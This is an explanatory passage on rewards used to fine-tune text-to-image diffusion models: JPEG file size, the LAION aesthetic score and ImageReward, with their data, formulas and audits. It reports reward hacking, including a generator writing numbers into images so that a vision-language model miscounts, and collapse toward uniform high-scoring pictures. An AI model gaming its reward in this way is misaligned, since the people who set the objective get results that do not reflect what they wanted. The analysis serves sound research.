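| ImageNet, 256 by 256 (Hwang and colleagues) | | | |
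| DPO | 30.98 | 18.01 | 37.87 |
| Their own method | 30.98 | 19.20 | 46.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 (Hwang and colleagues) | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| DPO | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their own method | 1.30 | 0.95 | 1.62 |

Hwang and colleagues tested four training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the reward favored small files, reward-weighted regression produced the smallest, at 0.86 kilobytes. But when they reversed the reward to favor large files, it still produced smaller files than the original model, at 0.92 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning also shrank the files under both rewards. Most of the two methods' apparent success in the small-file task therefore probably came from general damage to the pictures.

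The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a held-out measure, supports this reading. It compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower values mean a closer match. FID rose from 2.90 for the original model to between 110 and 175 for the two methods. Hwang and colleagues' method reached 162 in the small-file task, so its pictures also moved a long way from the originals, but it raised the reward in both directions.

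The file sizes for CIFAR-10 also understate the changes. If the encoder writes its usual header of roughly 600 bytes, the header takes up nearly half of the original 1.30 kilobytes, and training cannot remove it. A fall from 1.30 to 0.86 kilobytes would then mean that the picture data shrank by more than 60 per cent.

JPEG file size can be measured exactly, but comparing training methods by it can still be unfair if their generators started at different file sizes and FIDs. Hwang and colleagues compare their method with published results for DPOK and for a method based on q-learning (which learns to predict future reward), both applied to a different CIFAR-10 generator. At 1.40 kilobytes, q-learning had an FID of 89.79 and DPOK 138.89, while their own method had an FID of 9.32 at 1.42 kilobytes. But the other generator started at 1.10 kilobytes with an FID of 29.90, and theirs started at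 1.29 kilobytes with an FID of 3.90, so the older methods had added 0.30 kilobytes and the new one only 0.13. When Hwang and colleagues increased $\beta$ until their model had added 0.33 kilobytes, its FID was 56.96, still the lowest of the three but by a much smaller margin.

### Noise and the counting exploit

File size was measured correctly throughout training, which supports calling this a clean test even though the large-file model collapsed into noise. Noise takes more bytes than a picture of a wolf, so the model did increase the reward. The experimenter also wanted the picture to still show the animal, but the reward didn't measure that.

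Black and colleagues saw a different kind of failure when they trained a model to draw a given number of animals. The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt in meaning. The image generator began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One sample has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA based the number in its description on the writing, so the description matched the prompt even though the picture did not. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

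Black and colleagues describe both the counting exploit and the collapse into noise as over-optimisation, but the two problems need different remedies. The counting reward was meant to detect the right number of animals, but its counts were wrong, so a vision-language model that counted accurately would have removed the exploit. Measuring file size more accurately would not have prevented the collapse. To prevent it, the trainer has to add something the reward omits, such as a KL penalty or a second score for whether the animal is visible.

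A second score that checks for the animal would come from a neural network, which makes errors that training could exploit. If the combined reward then failed to rise, or rose while the pictures got worse, the experimenter could no longer rule out a faulty reward model. File size is a clean test only when used alone, and then nothing in the reward keeps the animal in the picture.

### Who still uses it, and for what

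Researchers still widely used JPEG file size as a reward in 2025 and 2026, though many no longer trained the model and instead steered each image while the model generated it. They chose file size mainly because it has no useful derivative, so a method that works on it should also work on other rewards that return only a number.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) makes this purpose explicit. It uses JPEG size as a substitute for scientific objectives such as fluid simulations and the docking scores used in drug discovery, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein. The method estimates a direction of improvement from reward values alone. The evaluation also includes four learned scores: PickScore (another model of human preferences), HPSv2, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. JPEG size is only a partial substitute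 because an encoder can score thousands of pictures in the time a fluid simulation may need for one result. Success on file size therefore doesn't show that a method can work with few reward evaluations.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses both file-size rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its method alternates between searching for varied, high-scoring pictures and training the model on them. The search can use the reward's derivative to propose candidates when there is one. File size has no derivative it can use, so these tasks test whether the search still works when it can only sample candidates and favour the better ones.

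*CoDe* (2025) examines how far a model has to move from its normal output to gain a given amount of reward. At intervals during denoising, the method generates several continuations and keeps a high-scoring one. CoDe achieves almost the same file-size reward as a version that chooses at every step, with less than half the KL divergence, but only in the range before over-optimisation. With more than seven candidates, choosing at every step gives a higher reward but a much larger divergence.

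*ReDiF* (2025) adds file size to the reward in distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what previously took many. It pairs compressibility, which favours removing fine detail, with a sharpness reward, which favours concentrating detail in narrow edges. The paper does not claim to be the first to train on a reward without a derivative, since DDPO had already done so with JPEG size.

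*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) focuses on a model's worst results instead of its average, examining the 20 per cent of pictures with the lowest reward for prompts such as "cat", "dog" and "rabbit". File size suits this purpose because a picture in the bottom fifth certainly has a large file, whereas a picture with a low preference score might be good but misjudged. The paper also warns against treating smoother, less detailed pictures as better or more diverse.

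Two 2026 papers use both file-size rewards to check whether a faster training method works beyond the usual learned scores. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train only on the denoising steps they expect to matter, on average from about step 5 to step 32. Their reward curves rise above those of DDPO and three other methods for both small and large files, but the main measurements of time saved come from the aesthetic score and PickScore. *PAST* (2026) uses the same four baselines and lists both file-size rewards among its training targets.

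Readers can't compare raw rewards across papers because the implementations convert file size to reward differently. For a 100-kilobyte picture, ByteDance's code gives a compressibility reward of −0.2. *ReDiF* divides the size by 100 kilobytes, which gives −1. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) divides it by 10,000, which gives −10 if the size is in bytes. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) works with 64 by 64 pictures and prints the formula $1-(b_{\max}-b)/b$, where $b$ is the number of bytes and $b_{\max}$ is 3,000. This formula favours large files, giving 0.5 for a 2,000-byte file and 1 for a 3,000-byte file. It is presumably a misprint, since the paper calls the reward compressibility.

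Training libraries such as ByteDance's still include the reward. The documentation of DRLX describes its toy rewards, which include one for the average blueness of a picture, as "intended primarily for debugging". This is a practical application of the testbed argument, since a programmer whose training program can't make pictures bluer or files smaller should check the code for mistakes before blaming a reward model.

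### When in the denoising process file size takes shape

*Steepest Guidance* applies its compressibility guidance during the first 10 of 50 steps on the FLUX model and the first 50 of 160 on Stable Diffusion. For ImageReward and PickScore, it uses the later steps. The paper's reason is that compressibility depends on global structure, which forms early in denoising. Fine texture also affects file size, but it appears late.

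Barceló and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained different parts of the denoising process. Both file-size rewards did better with earlier, noisier steps, while the aesthetic score did better with later ones. This is probably because leaving out the background reduces file size the most, and whether a picture has a background is a matter of composition.

A method's success on file size may depend partly on which steps it trains. A researcher who tested only on this reward could favour early steps and then get worse results on a learned score.

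### File size as a control for learned rewards

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies whether learned rewards change the apparent race or gender of people in pictures, or sexualise them, when an algorithm adjusts the starting noise to raise the score. Some of these changes might come from the generator or the adjustment process. To estimate that share, the paper includes Incompression, a reward related to the JPEG reward that increases the picture's high-frequency DCT coefficients. Incompression wasn't trained on data, so it can't have learned preferences from raters or photographs.

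The reasoning is sound about the reward's origin, but a reward without training data can still favour some content. Bare skin is smooth, whereas hair and patterned cloth contain fine detail. A reward for high frequencies might therefore favour clothing over skin for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. If so, the control itself would cause part of the difference between its results and those of a learned reward.

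### Limits of the test

JPEG file size doesn't depend on the prompt, so a good result doesn't show that a training method keeps images matched to their prompts. The experiments on faces and CIFAR-10 don't use text prompts, and Hwang and colleagues list the lack of a text-to-image test as a limitation.

JPEG file size also has no learned errors for the generator to exploit. This makes a failed run easier to interpret, but it means the reward can't be used to test remedies for such errors. One remedy is to average several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Correct JPEG encoders with the same settings would produce almost identical file sizes, so averaging them would not help.

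File size is also a limited test of whether training reduces diversity, because a varied set of pictures can still have small files. Barceló and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a sample contains. The original face model scored 10.34, calculated from CLIP embeddings. After DDPO training, the score rose to 13.04 when the reward favored small files and fell to 8.63 when it favored large ones. It fell to 4.55 when the reward was the aesthetic score. The rise doesn't mean that the model preserved its original variety, since the new pictures may differ in ways that real faces do not. But a researcher who tested a remedy for diversity collapse only on compressibility would have had little collapse to prevent.

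Held-out scores can also give conflicting evidence about how much damage a file-size reward has done. On ImageNet pictures, Hwang and colleagues' method raised the average file size from 30.98 to 46.68 kilobytes. The aesthetic score rose from 4.67 to 4.92, which suggests the pictures got better, but FID rose from 3.41 to 27.57, which suggests they got worse. Part of the FID increase is unavoidable, because pictures with files about 50% larger can't have the same statistics as the original photographs. Neither score shows whether people would still want the pictures.

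Finally, file size may be too easy a target to separate good methods from one another. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Wu, Hao and colleagues, compared six reward backpropagation set-ups on seven rewards, giving each two hours on four graphics processors. One reward was the differentiable JPEG substitute, the error between a picture and its compressed version. The average error was 0.0038 for the paper's own method, DRTune, 0.0043 for a version of ReFL, and 0.0097 for the weakest set-up. On another reward, which measured how far a picture differed from its mirror image, DRTune reached 0.055 while the other five stayed between 0.725 and 0.784. Those five failed on symmetry even though the JPEG task showed only moderate differences between the methods. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to too little training of the early steps, which determine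 a picture's layout. The JPEG substitute isn't a count of bytes, however, and the table gives no error for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much each method improved compression.

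## The LAION aesthetic score

Unlike JPEG file size, the LAION aesthetic score reflects some human judgement. It is a linear formula that predicts from a picture's CLIP embedding how highly people would rate the picture. The formula is simple enough that one can work out on paper what training on it should do to an image generator, then compare this with the results of DDPO and DRaFT.

### The ratings behind the score

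LAION released the score in August 2022 as a tool for sorting web images. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes models that predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Version 1 learned from 5,000 ratings. Version 2, the one used in the reward experiments below, learned from three collections:

- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) supplied 176,000 ratings of pictures that early AI generators had made from users' prompts.
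- LAION-Logos supplied 15,000 logos with ratings, so that the model could also judge pictures containing lettering.
- Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) supplied 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a website that runs photography contests.

Black and colleagues mention only the 176,000 ratings. Their description leaves out the contest photographs, which outnumber everything else in the training data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tracked down all three collections and counted their contents:

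| | SAC | LAION-Logos | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 146,372 | 26,730 | 255,530 |
| Share of all training images | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| Average ratings per image | 1.2 | 1.48 | 210.1 |
| Raters | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts | Members of the contest website |
| Meaning of a rating | Liking for the picture by itself | Liking for the picture by itself | Standing within a contest theme |

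These counts agree with LAION's for SAC, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings, but not for the logos. The reason for the difference is unclear.

The collections also measure different things. Votes in AVA come from contests on a theme, such as skyscapes, and reflect how a photograph compares with others on that theme. Contests on unpleasant themes such as fear drew lower votes, so a model trained on the raw averages may score a photograph lower for its mood. Averaging also removes disagreement. A photograph that half the voters give a 9 and half give a 3 gets the same 6 as one that everybody finds fairly good. According to Taylor and colleagues, the researchers who compiled AVA found that unconventional photographs tended to divide voters.

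The number of votes per picture probably matters too. Most SAC pictures have just one rating, so a single volunteer can give a picture a score of 10, which an average of 200 votes almost never approaches. The highest target values in the training data therefore probably belong mostly to AI-generated pictures, even though most of the training pictures are photographs. This would explain why, according to Black and colleagues, the highest-rated images mostly contain artwork.

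The 50 most active volunteers produced 87.4 per cent of the SAC ratings. SAC's documentation warns that the participants were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, that most of them presumably lived in the United States and Europe, and that their taste would lean toward fantasy and the esoteric.

### A linear model, chosen by eye

Schuhmann trained several small neural networks on the CLIP embeddings of these images. Some applied a nonlinear function between their layers and predicted the ratings with slightly lower error, but LAION kept a linear model because Schuhmann found its ranking of web images the most appealing.

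That decision has some merit. A model's error on contest photographs and AI pictures doesn't show how well it will rank billions of web images, most of which resemble neither, and a more flexible model can give erratic scores to unfamiliar images. But Schuhmann doesn't make this argument, and he reports no test with other viewers. Taylor and colleagues found an unlisted YouTube video in which he explains that he also used his own taste to balance the three collections, and decided to include each once. He asked for volunteers to improve the model, but as of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

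### From filter to reward

LAION built the score to select training data. LAION used it to rate the 2.37 billion images with English captions in its LAION-5B collection, and published subsets of those scoring above various thresholds. The sizes of these subsets show how common scores above each threshold are.

| Score | Images at or above it | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
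| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The typical web image scores about 4.5. A quarter of the images reach 5, but only one in 200 reaches 6 and one in about 3,800 reaches 6.5. A half-point gain near the top of this range is therefore much larger than it sounds on a scale from 1 to 10.

The team behind Stable Diffusion trained version 1 of the model on LAION's subset of images scoring 5 and above. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model in the DDPO and DRaFT experiments, had therefore already learned from images selected with this score. Using the score as a reward moves the model further in the same direction.

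### Five layers that amount to one

The published scorer looks like a small neural network. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, part of a library of image-quality measures, reproduces it. The program passes the picture through CLIP ViT-L/14, a mid-sized version of CLIP, which produces an embedding of 768 numbers. It divides the embedding by its length to get a vector $z$ of length 1. Five layers then convert the 768 numbers to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and 1, the score.

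Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Networks normally apply a nonlinear function after each layer, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In this code the ReLUs are still visible, but a comment mark in front of each one disables it. Only dropout remains between the layers. Dropout sets random values to zero during training and does nothing when the finished scorer runs. With matrices $W_1$ to $W_5$ and constants $b_1$ to $b_5$, the score is

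$$s=W_5\big(W_4(W_3(W_2(W_1z+b_1)+b_2)+b_3)+b_4\big)+b_5$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$s=\underbrace{W_5W_4W_3W_2W_1}_{w^\top}\,z+\underbrace{W_5W_4W_3W_2b_1+W_5W_4W_3b_2+W_5W_4b_3+W_5b_4+b_5}_{b}$$

The product of the five matrices has one row and 768 columns, so it is a single vector $w$. The second group of terms doesn't involve the picture at all and adds up to one number $b$. The whole stack is therefore

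$$s=w\cdot z+b$$

The predictor's five layers have 927,969 parameters, but together they compute a linear function that could produce exactly the same scores with 769. This explains why Black and colleagues describe the predictor as a linear model, while Clark and colleagues call it a feedforward neural network, which is the form its code takes.

A version with working ReLUs also exists. The copy of the weights in camenduru's *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has one file labelled "linear" and another "relu". The library loads a linear file whose name lists all three training collections. GitFront's *aesthetic scorer*, a copy of the scorer in training code that builds on Flow-GRPO, also has the five layers without ReLUs. This copy turns off gradient calculation, so it works for policy gradient but not for reward backpropagation.

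### What the formula implies

Because $z$ has length 1, the score depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the picture's embedding and $w$:

$$s=\lVert w\rVert\cos\varphi+b$$

Training on this score rewards movement in a single direction in CLIP's space, that of $w$. If $w$ has length 10 and $b$ is 3 (invented values), a picture at 75.5 degrees to $w$ scores 5.5, and one at 66.4 degrees scores 7. All pictures at the same angle get the same score, whatever they show.

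The formula for the aesthetic score does not use the prompt. Ordinary CLIP matching compares a picture's embedding with its caption's embedding. The aesthetic score replaces the caption's embedding with $w$, as if every picture had the same caption.

The highest score the formula can give is $\lVert w\rVert+b$, when $z$ points exactly along $w$. With the invented values above, this is 13, since the formula's output isn't limited to the raters' scale of 1 to 10. The highest score a real picture can get is probably lower, because real pictures occupy only part of the space of possible vectors and there may be none with that exact embedding.

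The formula also has a consequence for variety. The average score of many pictures is

$$\bar s=w\cdot\bar z+b$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of their embeddings. A batch of varied pictures scores no better than a batch of similar ones with the same average embedding. The average reaches the maximum only if every picture has the embedding $w/\lVert w\rVert$. If no picture can reach that point, the best a model can do is to produce only the pictures nearest to it in angle. File size has no such single target in CLIP's space. A blank red picture and a blank blue one make almost equally small files.

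Before the adjustment for fixed length, the derivative of the score with respect to $z$ is $w$ for every picture. The scorer therefore has none of the flat regions where the derivative of a ReLU network can vanish and stall training, which makes it unusually easy to optimise by reward backpropagation. It also can't represent a preference that depends on context, such as liking strong colour in landscapes but not in portraits, unless CLIP's embedding already represents that combination.

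### DDPO on 45 animals

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this score with prompts drawn from a list of 45 common animals, compared with the 398 they used for file size. As with file size, DDPO beat reward-weighted regression. During training, the model's output changed from naturalistic images to stylised artwork, much of it resembling drawings.

For one prompt, "wolf", they compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the model's weights alone. At each denoising step, this method predicts the finished picture, computes the derivative of the score, and moves the current array in the direction that would raise it. The averages come from 50 pictures each:

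| Method | Average score for "wolf" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 | 0.03 |

DDPO raised the average score by 0.68 points, while guidance raised it by 0.19. A standard error of 0.03 over 50 pictures implies that the untrained model's pictures typically differed from their average by about 0.2 points. DDPO's gain was roughly three times that, so the average picture after training scored higher than nearly all of the untrained model's pictures. Guidance also took almost two minutes per picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with four seconds for a model that has finished training.

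During training, Black and colleagues also measured the score for 38 animals outside the list and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. It rose for both groups, though less for the objects. This is likely with a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, because a style that scores well for a wolf can also score well for a toaster. The increase therefore isn't evidence that the model learned what makes a good picture of a toaster.

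### The faulty scorer

The original results have a serious flaw. One of the DDPO paper's authors wrote on GitHub that he could not reproduce the aesthetic experiment when he rewrote the JAX code in PyTorch, another programming library. The JAX and PyTorch scorers gave the same pictures completely different scores, and he traced the problem to the CLIP embedding. He wrote that the "stylized line drawing" results are reproducible only on Google's TPU chips.

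The best-known result of training on this score, photographs turning into drawings, therefore shows the effect of a faulty version of the score. The fault would have been hard to notice from the reward curve, because DDPO raised the number that the faulty program computed. The comparison between DDPO and reward-weighted regression doesn't show what the real aesthetic score rewards, but it may still hold as a comparison of optimisers if both used the same faulty program.

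The DDPO team repeated the experiment for Clark and colleagues, and in the corrected run DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries.

The DDPO paper doesn't mention the fault, so it's unclear which scorer produced the "wolf" figures. If DDPO trained on the faulty version while guidance, which ran on a GPU, used a correct one, the comparison was unfair to one of them. The 6.63 for "wolf" and the corrected 7.4 also can't form a single curve, because they come from different sets of prompts, different numbers of queries and possibly different scorers.

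### DRaFT: faster, then one kind of picture

Clark and colleagues used the same 45 animals and the same base model, but trained it with DRaFT, which uses reward backpropagation. They report that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If that is a ratio of reward queries, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 queries, or about 60 batches of four pictures, to match the score DDPO reached with 50,000.

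The size of the gap makes sense given the formula, since reward backpropagation starts with the exact direction, $w$, while DDPO uses only the scores. DRaFT's performance declined as the number of denoising steps it differentiated through increased beyond 10.

Clark and colleagues also tried to raise the score without training, by searching for a phrase to put around the animal's name. Their best prompt asked for a stunning, beautiful oil painting with cinematic lighting and golden hour light. Because the search used the real scorer, it is better evidence of what the score favours than the line drawings are, and it also suggests that the score favours artwork. Users can therefore get part of the effect of aesthetic training by changing the prompt, although they can't get an exact file size that way.

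Training improved the pictures at first, but all the methods compared eventually produced very similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and see it as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. The deficiency here is in the formula, since the average score is highest when all pictures share the best available embedding. Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety but failed. The face model of Barceló and colleagues also lost much of its variety under this reward.

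Neither experiment asked people to rate the pictures after training, so the published results don't show that people would have given the animal pictures an average of 7.4. Only one in 3,800 web images reaches even a level well below that. The training data probably contained few examples with scores that high, and the formula extrapolates in a straight line in that range.

### Whose taste the score encodes

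The direction $w$ summarises the preferences of particular people about particular images. To find out which images score highly, Taylor and colleagues examined three sets: LAION's subset of 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5, 249,351 images of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. They computed the scores for the museum and WikiArt sets themselves. In each set they compared images above and below 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to define high quality.

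#### Medium and culture

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The table shows selected departments, with shares calculated from the audit's counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 |
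| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

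Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score ranks Western art above art from most of the rest of the world, which they call an imperial gaze. They add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures over objects may explain part of the difference. Judging by their numbers, it probably explains a lot of it. European sculpture and decorative art has a median of 4.72, and the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania has 4.71. Greek and Roman art, the foundation of the Western tradition, has the lowest median of all. At the rate for European sculpture, two of the 6,191 African, American and Oceanian works would be expected to reach 6, so finding none would not be surprising.

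The flat works provide better evidence of a cultural preference. According to the audit, the top-scoring pieces came from Western or Japanese artists, although the Asian Art department also holds Chinese, Korean and Indian paintings. Comparing paintings of similar subjects from different traditions would be a fairer test than comparing department averages, which mix paintings with bowls and armour.

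#### Subject and style

WikiArt avoids most of this problem, since nearly everything in it is a flat picture. Subject made a large difference to the score:

| Category | Median score | Works | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 4,602 | 539 |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 14,112 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 13,358 | 505 |
| Nude paintings | 5.45 | 1,923 | 3 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 4,968 | 0 |
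| Impressionism | 5.89 | 13,060 | 646 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 10,733 | 634 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 2,235 | 12 |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 1,483 | 2 |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 per cent of WikiArt but 73 per cent of the works that scored at least 6.5. Cityscapes were the most likely to reach that score, largely because of two painters of Paris streets, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of their 384 works, 376 reached 6.5. If all 384 count as cityscapes, about 4 per cent of the other cityscapes reached it, close to the shares for landscapes and portraits. Cortès has a median score of 7.09, compared with 5.51 for Pablo Picasso, 5.22 for Andy Warhol and 5.17 for Salvador Dalí. The animal images from DDPO's corrected run averaged 7.4, which is higher than any of these medians.

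The LAION aesthetic score seems to favour recognisable scenes in a conventional, painterly style. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing it as a measure of photorealism, and they think the many photographs in its training data may be the reason. The pattern is real, but "photorealism" is the wrong name for it. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have a slightly higher median score than realist ones. In the museum, European paintings were about seven times as likely as photographs to reach 6.5, although the photographs' age may have lowered their scores. The prompt that raised the score most asked for an oil painting. A preference for conventional, painterly scenes would penalise abstract art without favouring photographs over paintings, which removes most of the apparent conflict between the audit and the artwork that DDPO produced.

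#### Gender and identity

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues used captions instead of museum records. They compared how often words for groups of people appeared in captions of images scoring at least 6.5 with the number expected by chance. "Woman" and "women" were the most over-represented terms and appeared in 15,706 captions. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims appeared less often than expected, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians appeared more often.

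The audit links the result for women to the male gaze, the tendency of Western art to present women for a male viewer. Word counts alone can't establish this, because captions that mention women may come disproportionately from fashion and portrait photographers, whose pictures would score well with any subject. Comparing scores for pictures of men and women with similar lighting and composition would separate the two explanations.

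Some of the word counts are also hard to interpret. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) were under-represented to the same degree, but "white" appeared in 9,617 high-scoring captions and "Latino" in 26. Many of the 9,617 captions presumably use "white" to describe an object, such as a wall or a dress. Taylor and colleagues also point out that captions often don't mention white people's race.

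#### Where the preferences come from

The audit's history of the score suggests plausible sources for these preferences: English-speaking contest photographers, a few hundred AI enthusiasts, and one founder who chose the model by eye. It can't show how much each contributed. CLIP may also be a source, since $w$ can only combine features that CLIP represents, which it learned from captioned web images. Training the same linear formula on ratings from a different group of people, with CLIP unchanged, would show how much depends on the raters. The founder chose the model's form and the data mix but didn't supply the ratings, so the audit's claim that he designed the score to his own taste is only partly right.

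#### From ranking to training

Using a scorer with these preferences as a reward, rather than to filter a dataset, changes what a model draws. In WikiArt the median portrait scored 0.96 points higher than the median abstract painting, which is more than DDPO's gain of 0.68 points for "wolf". A model that trains on prompts for abstract paintings could therefore gain more by adding a face or a street than by making better abstract art, and the scorer would not penalise the picture for no longer matching its prompt. Normalising the reward separately for each prompt doesn't prevent this, because the most figurative pictures for each prompt would still tend to score highest. Neither DDPO's nor DRaFT's aesthetic experiment could reveal such a shift, because their only training prompts were 45 common animals.

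## ImageReward

ImageReward takes both the picture and the prompt as input, so unlike the LAION aesthetic score, it can measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained it on people's rankings of generated pictures and published it with a training method, ReFL.

### Collecting the comparisons

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts by real users and the pictures generated from them. To avoid near-duplicates, Xu and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and favoured prompts in regions where they had selected few others. This gave 10,000 prompts with four to nine pictures each, and 8,878 prompts remained after they discarded invalid annotations. The topics were still uneven. Almost two thirds of these prompts were about people or art, and only 413 were about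 animals, the subject of the DDPO and DRaFT experiments described so far.

The annotators worked for a professional annotation company. Before hiring them, Xu and colleagues tested how well their judgements agreed with those of the researchers and of other annotators. One annotator handled each prompt, in three stages:

1. Classify the prompt by topic and flag it if it was unclear or harmful.
2. Rate each picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, for alignment (how well it matches the prompt) and for fidelity (whether it is free of errors such as extra legs), and tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, blur or violence.
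3. Rank the pictures by dragging them into five slots from best to worst, with at most two pictures per slot.

An inspector then checked the result. The work took two months and produced 136,892 comparisons.

Each comparison is a pair of pictures from one ranking. A strict ranking of six pictures yields 15 pairs. A ranking of nine pictures yields at most 32, because there are only five slots and at least four pairs must tie. Each prompt yielded about 15 pairs on average. The "137k expert comparisons" in the paper's abstract therefore come from fewer than 9,000 rankings and amount to far fewer than 137,000 independent judgements.

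When the criteria conflicted, the annotation guidelines usually put fidelity and harmlessness before alignment. Annotators were supposed to prefer a well-drawn picture that missed part of the prompt to a less well-drawn one that matched it, unless the better match was only slightly worse in other respects.

### How often people agreed

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 further prompts with 778 pairs of pictures. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

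| | Agreement with a researcher | Agreement with an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| Another annotator | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| CLIP similarity of picture and prompt | 57.8% | 54.3% |

Two annotators agreed 65.3 per cent of the time, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator about as often. Whether a better scorer could do much better depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair has a picture most people prefer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.653 when $p$ is about 0.78. A scorer that always picked the popular choice would then agree with a single annotator 78 per cent of the time. But if about 31 per cent of the pairs were obvious to everyone and annotators chose at random on the rest, two annotators would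 also agree 65.3 per cent of the time, and no scorer could beat that figure. The highest agreement a scorer could reach is somewhere between 65.3 and 78 per cent.

On the paper's main test set of 466 prompts, ImageReward gave the higher score to the picture the annotator preferred in 65.1 per cent of pairs. The 38.6 per cent advantage over CLIP reported in the paper's introduction seems to come from a different test, in which people compared the pictures each scorer ranked highest out of up to 64. They preferred ImageReward's top-ranked pictures 69.3 per cent of the time, and subtracting the remaining 30.7 per cent gives 38.6.

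### The network and its loss

ImageReward is built on BLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. BLIP's text encoder uses cross-attention, so the representation of each word draws on the relevant parts of the picture. For the prompt "a black apple and a green backpack", BLIP can combine "black" with the region showing the apple before it produces an overall result, whereas CLIP compares its picture and text embeddings only at the end. A small network called the scoring head turns BLIP's combined representation into a single number $f_\theta(T,x)$ for prompt $T$ and picture $x$.

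Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(f_\theta(T,x_i)-f_\theta(T,x_j)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $x_i$ is the picture the annotator ranked higher. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first picture. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent. A gap of 1.0 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$, or about 73 per cent. If the annotator did prefer that picture, the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.731=0.31$. If the annotator preferred the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap.

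The network quickly overfitted its training data, and Xu and colleagues got the best accuracy by freezing 70 per cent of its transformer layers. They also tried CLIP in place of BLIP. The CLIP version reached an accuracy of 63.0 per cent when trained on the full set of about 8,000 prompts, and the BLIP version matched that with only 1,000 prompts.

The loss depends only on differences in score between pictures made for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every picture made for one prompt would leave it unchanged. Annotators gave higher ratings to pictures whose prompts contained many phrases like "8k" and "highly detailed", but this difference between prompts did not affect the loss. People would therefore not necessarily prefer a picture with an ImageReward of 0.8 for one prompt to a picture with 0.3 for another. Policy gradient methods that normalise the reward separately for each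 prompt avoid this problem, because they too compare only pictures with the same prompt.

### The scale of the score

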